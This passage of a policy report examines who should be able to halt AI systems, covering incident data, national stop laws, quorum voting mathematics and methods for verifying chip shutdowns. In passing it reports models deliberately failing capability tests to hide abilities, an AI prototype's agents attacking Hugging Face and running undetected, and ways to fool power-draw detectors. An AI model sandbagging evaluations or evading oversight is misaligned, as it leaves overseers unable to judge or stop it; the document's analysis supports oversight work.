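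Agents were also the systems most likely to be halted, with 32% stopped compared with 18% of other systems. Perez says his evidence can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that many of the agents were driverless cars, which often need a permit that an agency can suspend. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company Pony.ai's permit in 2021.

### How firm the numbers are

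The two models agreed in 91% of cases on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop was possible. Even these figures overstate the models' reliability, because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, the models scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 on the three questions. Perez also deliberately chose 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the answer in five.

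The finding that most harmful systems were never stopped holds up fairly well when the count is limited to the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. Of those, 83% had no stop.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less certain, and there is no agreement figure for it. It also depends on Perez's rule that the models record the missing element as legal when people spread AI-generated fakes through online platforms. His reason is that victims mainly lack a cross-border remedy and a legal duty on platforms to remove the material. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Counting those 249 as missing technology would lower the share missing authority from 80% to 41%.

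Perez's rule is defensible, since a platform can delete a fake video today if the law requires it. But deleting the video doesn't stop the model that made it. These cases are a good argument for takedown laws, but they offer little guidance on who should be able to halt a frontier model.

The 340 unused stops may be more relevant. Perez included many borderline cases, so the number is probably too high, but the description fits OpenAI in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company had the right and the ability to end its test run, but its on-call staff didn't recognise what they were looking at. A regulator with the power to order a stop would have helped only if it had seen and understood the evidence sooner.

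### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez then surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including laws, an international convention, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop. None of them covers the servers an agent's program runs on, the chips or the power supply, which are three of his six sites for halting an agent.

Perez's count of seven out of forty makes governments look weaker than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which no one would expect to include a shutdown power over a frontier model. Perez also leaves out general laws that happen to apply to AI, such as vehicle codes, and his seven don't include the export rules used to take Fable 5 offline in June. But using a law written for another purpose has a drawback. In June, it meant that nobody knew what Anthropic had to fix to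 get its models back.

One of the seven is a California law that requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Other customers can keep using the system. California's SB 53 isn't among the seven. It requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger, but it doesn't let the officials who receive the report stop the model.

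The main foreign provisions differ a good deal in what they can reach:

| Provision | Who may order or make the stop | Trigger | Does it reach a running system? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU stop button (Article 14) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That person's judgment | Yes | Not yet in force |
| EU deployer duty (Article 26) | The organisation using the system | Reason to think that normal use presents a risk | Yes, but only its own use | Not yet in force |
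| EU power over models (Article 93) | The European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Mainly the model's availability on the market | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Korean emergency shutdown | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Yes | In force |
| Vietnamese suspension | The competent state agency | A serious incident, or for some older systems a risk of serious harm | Yes | In force since March 1, 2026 |
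| Chinese service suspension | Regulators | A serious breach, or one the provider refuses to correct | It ends the service | In force |

### The European Union's button and its recall power

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a kill switch. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must let a human overseer halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority may press the button.

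The organisation using the system must also suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions could still create a risk. But the provider writes those instructions, and the organisation usually can't inspect the model. A hospital that noticed strange errors in its diagnostic system could stop using it and would have to report the risk, but it couldn't make another hospital stop.

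Neither duty applies yet. This summer the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, are that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities. These authorities have had enforcement powers since August, but enforcement can begin only where a country has set its authority up, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

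The European Commission's power over general-purpose models is already in force and is better suited to frontier AI. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the fine could reach $1.5 billion.

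The European Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident, so its trigger is broader than the one in the American Kill Switch Act. But its power applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never offered its research prototype to anyone, so there was nothing to withdraw. It is also unclear how far a recall reaches. The EU AI Act defines recall of an AI *system* to include disabling its use, but that definition doesn't mention models. A company could presumably comply by cutting off European customers while still running the same model in California.

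The same amending law may help with this because it makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include the best-known chatbots. The office gains the powers of a national market authority over those systems, including the power to withdraw or recall them. It must notify a country's national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system there.

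The European Commission has so far requested information from AI companies but has announced no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests that the AI Office sent on August 29. One set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On October 11 the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

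The European Commission is deliberately cautious. It describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Some people want it to move faster. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years and wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google, and he would probably react more strongly if it withdrew an American model.

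The EU has been more willing to act against a narrow and obvious harm. Since December 2 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban covers both using and selling these systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban fills part of the legal gap shown in Perez's data, where fakes make up a large share of the cases in which nobody had the authority to act.

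### Korea, Vietnam and China

Of these laws, Korea's has the clearest trigger for an emergency shutdown. If a system threatens imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, the head of any central government agency may ask its developer, user or service provider to shut it down, who must comply unless they have good cause not to. This power dates from 2020.

But Korean law doesn't require anyone to build the shutdown; the science minister may only recommend it. Perez also points out that no agency is in charge, so in an emergency twenty agency heads could each wait for another to act. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January, funds research into how to implement the shutdown, which suggests that nobody has fully worked out how to do it. The same law lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The detailed rules for one of those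 duties were still a draft on August 24, when the software industry group BSA asked the government to postpone them (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026).

Vietnam divides responsibility for stopping harmful AI more sensibly, and Perez considers its law the most complete national one. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities. A state agency can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail first.

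The agency has a stronger power over systems that were already running when the law took effect: it can have them suspended before any incident if it decides that they pose a risk of serious harm. This power applies only during the grace period for older systems, which Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) says ends on March 1, 2027, or September 1, 2027 in health, education and finance. After that, the agency would seem to need a serious incident before it could order a suspension. Vietnam would do better to make the temporary power permanent.

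China's rules mainly concern content. Under measures from 2023, a provider that finds its service producing illegal material must stop generating and spreading it, and correct the model. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Rules for chatbots that imitate human interaction, in force since July 15, go a little further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can also order a shutdown under these rules, but the highest fine is 200,000 yuan, which is negligible for a large company.

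These powers could take Moonshot's own service offline, but they would not stop people from running copies of Kimi K3 they have already downloaded. They also don't cover models that are still in training.

There is little public evidence of how often officials in these three countries have used their powers against AI systems. Korea and Vietnam would have trouble enforcing an order against a model on American servers. They could probably block access to it at home, but that would not protect them from an agent attacking over the internet.

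### Which holders the evidence favours

The incident record supports a government brake more than the other options, though less strongly than its headline number alone would indicate. Owners often left harmful systems running, and public bodies made about two-fifths of the stops. But in cases involving physical harm or agents, a government that could only give orders would often have had no working brake to use. Perez therefore wants the law to require working brakes as well, as the half of the Kill Switch Act that deals with capacity would. Published designs would help smaller companies, which may not be able to invent a brake themselves.

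The database can miss faults that a company quietly fixes before anyone is harmed, because there may be no incident to report. Supporters of developer control can therefore argue that it understates how often developers stop harmful AI themselves. Nobody knows how many such fixes are missing, but the database still includes hundreds of cases in which the owner could have acted and didn't.

Fakes give some support to people who distrust any central brake, because a platform can limit the harm from them without controlling the model. There is almost no evidence about a brake shared by rival states. The international convention, code of conduct and principles in Perez's survey include no binding way to stop AI, so nobody has tried one.

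All of this evidence concerns ordinary harm. Few of the 1,213 incidents involved software agents, and Perez classed the system as resisting a stop in only two. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept returning to the same political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when models were far weaker. The data end in May 2026, just before the June order and the attack on Hugging Face.

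A catastrophe would probably leave less time as well. Many of the institutional stops came after the first people had been hurt. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software the database counts as AI, after two fatal crashes. The grounding still protected later passengers, because the harm came one aircraft at a time. A swarm of AI agents could do most of its damage before regulators could respond to the first report. The small number of technical cut-offs in Perez's data is therefore a poor reason to leave them out of a law on frontier models.

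## How many hands should be able to pull the brake

A law that requires a working cut-off must also specify how many people may trigger it and how many of them must agree first. A false stop halts a system that was safe enough to continue, as Anthropic thinks happened to it in June. A missed stop leaves a dangerous system running, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they advised against ending the test run on June 27. Letting more people stop a system on their own leads to more false stops and fewer missed ones, while requiring more people to agree has the opposite effect.

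### One, three or all of five

Suppose *n* holders share a brake. They might be the developer, an evaluator inside the company, a regulator, a cloud provider and a foreign regulator. Each examines the system separately and votes on whether to stop it. Let *a* be the chance that a holder votes to stop a safe system, and *b* the chance that a holder misses a dangerous one.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a safe system | Chance of missing a dangerous one |
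|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop | 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ | *b*ⁿ |
| All must agree | *a*ⁿ | 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ |
| At least *k* of *n* must agree | C(*n*, *i*) × *a*ⁱ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for *i* from *k* to *n* | C(*n*, *i*) × (1 − *b*)ⁱ × *b*ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1 |

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* holders out of *n*, so C(5, 3) is 10. The last row is the general quorum rule, and the other two rows are the cases where *k* is 1 or *n*.

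Suppose five holders each wrongly condemn a safe system 5% of the time and miss a dangerous one 30% of the time. These rates are invented, but they describe people who are reluctant to condemn. If any one holder may stop a system, a safe system keeps running only when all five clear it. The chance of that is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance of a false stop is 22.6%. A dangerous system keeps running only if all five miss it, and the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

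| Votes needed to stop | False stops | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder decides alone | 5% | 30% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.24% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 47.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 83.2% |

Requiring two or three votes to stop a system results in fewer false stops and fewer failures to stop dangerous systems than letting one party decide, which is the best argument for sharing the brake. Requiring a unanimous vote would almost eliminate false stops, but it would let five out of six dangerous systems continue.

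The chance of a false stop also grows with repeated reviews. If the holders review a safe system every month, and their mistakes are independent from one month to the next, the any-one rule has a 95% chance of stopping it at least once in a year. That chance falls to 24% if two votes are needed and to 1.4% if three are needed.

### What each mistake costs

Which rule is best depends on the damage from each mistake and on how likely the system was to be dangerous in the first place. Call that prior chance *q*. The expected cost of a rule is then:

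*q* × (cost of a missed stop) × (chance of a missed stop) + (1 − *q*) × (cost of a false stop) × (chance of a false stop)

Suppose one system in a hundred is dangerous, a false stop costs $100 million and a missed stop costs $10 billion. The any-one rule, which lets a single party stop a system, then costs an average of $22.6 million per system reviewed. Requiring two votes costs $5.3 million, three votes $16.4 million and unanimity $83.2 million. If a missed stop costs $100 billion instead, the any-one rule becomes the cheapest at $24.8 million, compared with $33 million for two votes.

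The next table gives the break-even points. Each entry shows how many times worse a missed stop must be than a false one for that rule to do the least harm.

| Prior chance of danger | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 65 | Over 65 |
| 1% | 0.4 to 16 | 16 to 711 | Over 711 |
| 0.1% | 4 to 162 | 162 to 7,175 | Over 7,175 |

A simple majority isn't inherently the best quorum. These holders miss danger far more often than they raise false alarms, so a lower quorum usually works better. At a 1% chance of danger, requiring unanimity would lead to the least expected harm only if a false stop were about 120 times as harmful as a missed one, which is hard to imagine when someone can reverse the stop.

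At the other extreme, if a missed stop does more than about 31,500 times as much harm as a needless one, not running the system at all is better than relying on even the any-one rule. People who think a mistake could end humanity put the ratio far higher, which may be why some of them want a standing ban instead of a brake. Much of the argument over quorums is a disagreement about *q* and how much harm a disaster would do, which no voting rule can settle.

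### When five holders count as one

All of these figures assume that the holders make their mistakes independently. They often won't, because most of what anyone knows about a frontier model comes from its developer.

Suppose that, for one dangerous system in five, the developer's test results look clean and mislead every holder. Each holder misses 12.5% of the rest. Every holder still misses 30% of dangerous systems overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), as before. But the any-one rule now misses 20% instead of 0.24%, and adding more holders would hardly reduce that.

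This could easily happen. Perez describes experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, and a model that hides an ability from one evaluator would probably hide it from four others running the same test. So giving the holders different sources of evidence matters more than adding holders. One could read the internal logs, another could run its own tests, and a third could watch from outside for odd traffic, which is how Hugging Face caught agents that OpenAI had missed.

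Shared interests have a similar effect. If three of the five holders have invested in the developer and will never vote to stop it, the other two can't reach the three votes that a three-vote rule requires. Under the any-one rule, those two would still catch 91% of dangerous systems. But that rule would also let a holder who always wants a stop, such as a hostile competitor, stop every system, including safe ones.

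### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes a well-known argument against letting anyone act alone. It considers a group of *n* members who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step without the others' consent. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, and each member has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good idea, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of a false stop under the any-one rule.

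The decision falls to whoever makes the largest error in favour of acting, even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, when a typical error is as large as the harm, four members are enough for a roughly even chance that one goes ahead.

The mathematics of the unilateralist's curse covers people who block things as well as people who act rashly, though the name suggests only rash action. The paper's example is a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses.

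For AI, the curse therefore makes any action that one party can take alone too likely. If any of several companies can release a dangerous model, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. The most pessimistic party decides if any of several can halt a model. Requiring all of them to agree to a halt lets a single optimist block it, which is also the problem with vetoes in treaties.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their evidence, take a majority vote, or raise their own threshold for acting alone. Someone following the last suggestion asks what it would mean if they were the only one in favour of acting. Suppose one of the invented holders condemns a system when the prior chance of danger is 1%. She should put the chance that it is dangerous at 12%. If she then learns that the other four examined it and cleared it, the chance drops to 0.14%, which is below the prior.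 If one of the four also condemned it, the chance is 5.9%, and if two did, it is 73%.

This is good advice only when the others have looked, because silence from four colleagues who never opened the file isn't evidence of anything.

Sharing evidence has a drawback too, since people who confer may make the same mistake. Holders could record their own judgments before conferring. At OpenAI before the July attack, though, the bigger problem was too little sharing.

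The paper concedes that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority, which counts against its own argument. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. In the paper, Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good.

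If people hesitate to use a brake, letting any one of them pull it alone may correct for that hesitation instead of creating a bias toward stopping.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch those effects. He worries most about rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he thinks future AI involves all three. His drug example also suggests that an over-sensitive alarm can be useful if someone competent checks it soon afterwards.

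### The button nobody pressed

The formulas also assume that a holder who sees danger will act. Escalators are a good test of that assumption because anyone may stop one and the danger is usually visible.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called for help roughly 18 minutes after he fell. Perez writes that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside him until a transit employee did at 5:21.

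If each of those 12 people had independently had even a 30% chance of pressing the button, the chance that none of them would press it would have been only 1.4%. Either the individual chances were much lower or people influenced one another, and a single tragedy isn't enough to tell which. This one may also be unusual, since Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

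Some riders may not have thought of the button. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that after the death, the transit authority announced that anyone could press it in an emergency. The authority also ran a campaign to remind people. In June, passers-by used a stop button to free someone from an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On July 31 the Davis escalator caught another rider, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed the button and that the victim hurt a hand. The campaign may have helped, though news of the death would also have reminded people.

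Washington's transit authority once chose the opposite policy. It did not publicize the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

Hesitation adds more missed stops when the brake needs several votes. Suppose each of the five holders acts on only half of the dangers they notice. Missed stops then rise from 0.24% to 11.6% if any one holder can pull the brake, and from 16.3% to 76.5% if three votes are needed.

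### An alarm that someone else must check

Railways have divided the power to stop in several ways. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway gave drivers, guards and gatekeepers small explosive charges to clip to the track if something blocked the line. A driver who heard one explode had to stop and treat any silence that followed as a sign of danger. Any of these employees could therefore stop a train, and it stayed stopped if communication failed.

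Passengers got less power under an 1868 law, which gave them a way to contact the crew instead of a brake. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can stop at once or carry on to the next platform. This is sensible because people can get out of a smoke-filled carriage more safely at a station than in a tunnel. One British operator counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which is another reason to have someone check them.

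But the person who checks an alarm has to respond to it. In 2013, passengers at Holland Park station in London raised the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

Something similar happened ten years later at Clapham Common. An alarm stopped a departing train with two of its six cars already in the tunnel, and the doors stayed shut. About 100 of the 500 people on board got themselves out, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). Passengers and people on the platform broke some windows, and staff began opening the doors only about four and a half minutes after the train stopped, Railway Gazette reports. Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents blamed the evacuation on passengers not getting suitable information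 or seeing the action they expected (RAIB).

An engineer who reports an alarming training run and hears nothing may also act alone, perhaps by going to the press. A company that wants to keep the decision to stop with a few people has to show the others that it has listened to them.

### Stops that need an expert

Almost anyone can safely stop an escalator, but abruptly shutting down a refinery can release hot, pressurised chemicals. California divided the shutdown decision after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

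A disaster in Quebec shows why shutting down a machine safely can take expertise. In July 2013 firefighters put out a fire on a parked locomotive and shut down its engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and too few hand brakes were on to hold the train without them. The train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Stopping some AI agents safely will also take expertise, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

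Experts can also misread warnings. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but the operators put them down to a familiar fault. The release of toxic gas killed four workers.

Suppose any of the five holders can raise an alarm, but one further person must confirm it. If that person is no more accurate than the holders, false stops fall to 1.1%, but missed stops rise from 0.24% to 30.2%, which removes nearly all the benefit of having five holders. If the person misses only 10% of real dangers, missed stops fall to 10.2%. The person confirming alarms therefore needs more time, better evidence or more skill than the people who raise them, and California's "qualified operator" at least brings skill.

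Even skilled people may not stop when they should. When an approach to a runway is unstable, such as when the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing, the pilots should climb away and try again. Perez cites a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation in which they did so only about 3% of the time, though they have the authority, training and instruments to do it and need nobody else's agreement. Most of these landings probably end well, so pilots learn to continue. If five parties could each stop an AI system alone, but each independently acted on only 3% of dangers, together they would still miss 86% of them.

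Aviation has responded to hesitation with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. OpenAI's new automatic pauses go further and look like a better remedy than another vote.

### When several parties must carry out the stop

The number of people who may order a stop can differ from the number needed to carry it out. The Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008, took over computers and had them look for instructions at a changing list of web addresses. No single organisation could block all the addresses, so antivirus companies, internet service providers and the firms that register web addresses worked together voluntarily. Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

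A brake that depends on cooperation like this works as a unanimity rule, even if a single official gives the order. If an AI agent runs across three companies and each has a 90% chance of carrying out its part in time, the agent is fully stopped 73% of the time. With five companies, that falls to 59%.

Perez wants every company whose help would be needed to stop an agent to agree to a binding plan before the agent starts. This would do more for the 73% than any change in who votes. Volunteers were enough to organise the response to Conficker, but none of them had to switch off their own best-selling product.

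### Who raises the alarm, who halts and who restarts

These cases point towards dividing a stop into separate decisions, with a different number of hands for each.

Raising an alarm should be open to many people, because a false alarm does little harm if someone checks it quickly. Some recent AI laws do this. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety employees who report a serious danger. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The passengers at Holland Park were not kept informed. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a general-purpose model, but it can't order anything itself.

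The power to order a short pause could be almost as open. Any one of the five holders could pause a system for a day, while a longer stop would need two votes. The any-one rule would still produce false pauses 22.6% of the time. But if losses build up evenly, a one-day pause would cause one-eighteenth of the losses from the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline. The expected loss from false pauses would then equal that from about a 1.3% chance of a full false stop, which is less than the 2.3% chance under the two-vote rule. The holders would also have a day to gather evidence before voting.

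This suits a training run or an internal test, where a pause mostly delays the developer. It is much less suitable for a model that hospitals are using, where the first step might be to limit the dangerous function. Perez would go further for ovens, robots and other physical equipment that an agent controls, and require a manual stop that anyone present could use without a password or account. A child alone in a kitchen could then turn off an overheating oven.

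Restarting needs its own rule. If all five holders must approve a restart, any one of them can keep the system off, which has the same effect as a brake that any one holder can pull. With the same error rates, at least one holder would block a safe system from restarting 22.6% of the time. Chip licences that need several countries' consent would have this problem at every renewal.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, Europe on March 12 and the United States on March 13. None of them needed the others' permission, so the slowest regulator couldn't hold up the rest. Aviation regulators also have the most practice at restarts. The American order had no end date, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again.

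It also makes sense for someone other than the person who ordered a stop to judge whether it should end. An official who stopped a model by mistake may be slow to admit it, and the developer will nearly always think the model is ready. In June the Commerce Department ordered the stop, ran the centre that tested Anthropic's fix, and lifted the order. Perez found no AI law in force that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary who ordered a stop would also decide whether the developer had met the conditions for restarting.

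## Whether rivals can verify that a stop has happened

Rules for restarting a model depend on it having stopped. In July even OpenAI failed to notice that a copy of its prototype was running. A rival government would know far less about OpenAI's computers than OpenAI did and would have more reason to suspect a lie.

A country that promises a stop may be making any of four claims, and good evidence for one can be worthless for another.

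| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A training run has halted | Inspectors, power readings, training records | A saved copy that continues training elsewhere |
| A model is no longer served | Outsiders' attempts to use it, records of data leaving the site | Use by the developer's own staff and agents |
| No hidden site continues | Chip registries, satellites, informants | Small clusters, or a large one split into pieces |
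| The brake would work if someone pulled it | Drills, tests on a random sample of chips | Faults in whatever the drill didn't reach |

A complete shutdown is the easiest kind of stop to confirm, because an inspector only has to check that a data centre's chips are drawing no power. If two countries agree to stop training new models but keep serving old ones, the chips keep running, and the inspector has to work out what they are computing.

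### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors first need to know where the AI chips are. A registry would give each chip an identity number and record it at the factory, at the sale and at every later move. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this feasible for new chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three firms make the memory they need.

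A location check can then test whether a chip is where the registry puts it:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from it. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying its key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

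*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) gave location tracking through chip hardware its lowest readiness grade, meaning that no working prototype existed. That now looks out of date, at least for owners who cooperate. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has its own optional software, which works from network delays, according to The Decoder. CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

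Location checks can't verify a stop on their own, because a chip doesn't reply if its owner has turned it off or if its owner has disconnected it and put it back to use. Inspectors have to visit the site to tell which has happened.

Barnett and colleagues give data-centre inspections their highest grade because they face no technical obstacles. But a determined owner can fool an inspector. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China illegally and replaced them with dummies bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

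Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and guides' identities, look for tampered stickers and confirm that the machines run. They also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back particular chips chosen at random, which an owner with a warehouse of dummy chips could not do.

### What a working data centre reveals

Chips contain counters that record their activity, but the operator controls that hardware. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer sensors outside the chip, which a verifier can add to an existing data centre and protect against tampering. Its method uses power readings to set an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have occurred.

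*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the best recent test. Kimpson clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it answered requests. Kimpson then used those recordings, with no examples of training, to build a detector that flags anything unlike them. On a separate day, the chip alternated between permitted work and bursts of hidden training lasting five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

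The result is impressive, but the test was small. The model had 168 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 16,000 times larger. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm. The operator in the test also didn't adjust its disguises to beat the detector.

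A cheat could corrupt the recordings of permitted work that set the detector's alarm threshold. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms. The detector still caught ordinary training, so testing it that way did not expose the problem either. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip during these recordings, or make them on their own chips and hope the results carry over.

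Readings from a whole building would be cheaper to collect, but the evidence that they work is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its methods on simulated data because real measurements were not available.

Training records can provide some of the information that power readings lack. In the method Ansari describes, a developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records the data used. An inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the saved copy and compares the result with the next copy. If the records pass this check, the inspector can compare the computation they account for with what the chips could have done. Suppose an H100 chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. In 30 days, 10,000 of them could carry out about 10²⁵ operations. If the records account for only 6 × 10²⁴ and the power readings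 show no idle time, the remaining 4 × 10²⁴ would be enough for four training runs at the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Ansari thinks these protocols still need research.

It is harder to tell whether a model is still in use. In June, anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was gone, but a developer could keep serving a model to a few customers or sell it under another name. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to catch this. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed, producing a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data.

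Later, the verifier would choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator said an older, permitted model had written an answer, the facility could give that model the same question and compare the answers. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. This method is also the best answer so far to companies' worry about trade secrets, because the verifier never reads the data.

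Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Repeating a model's work exactly is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results each time. The device would also miss a model whose output never left the building, such as one helping to train its successor. That gap matters a lot to anyone who wants to slow automated AI research.

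### Sites that nobody has declared

All these methods apply to data centres that inspectors know about. In the table below, the times use the same assumed H100 speed, and the site descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten. The thresholds of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations come from the draft treaty and the FRONTIER Act.

| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | What might reveal the site |
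|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Enormous power use, which is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
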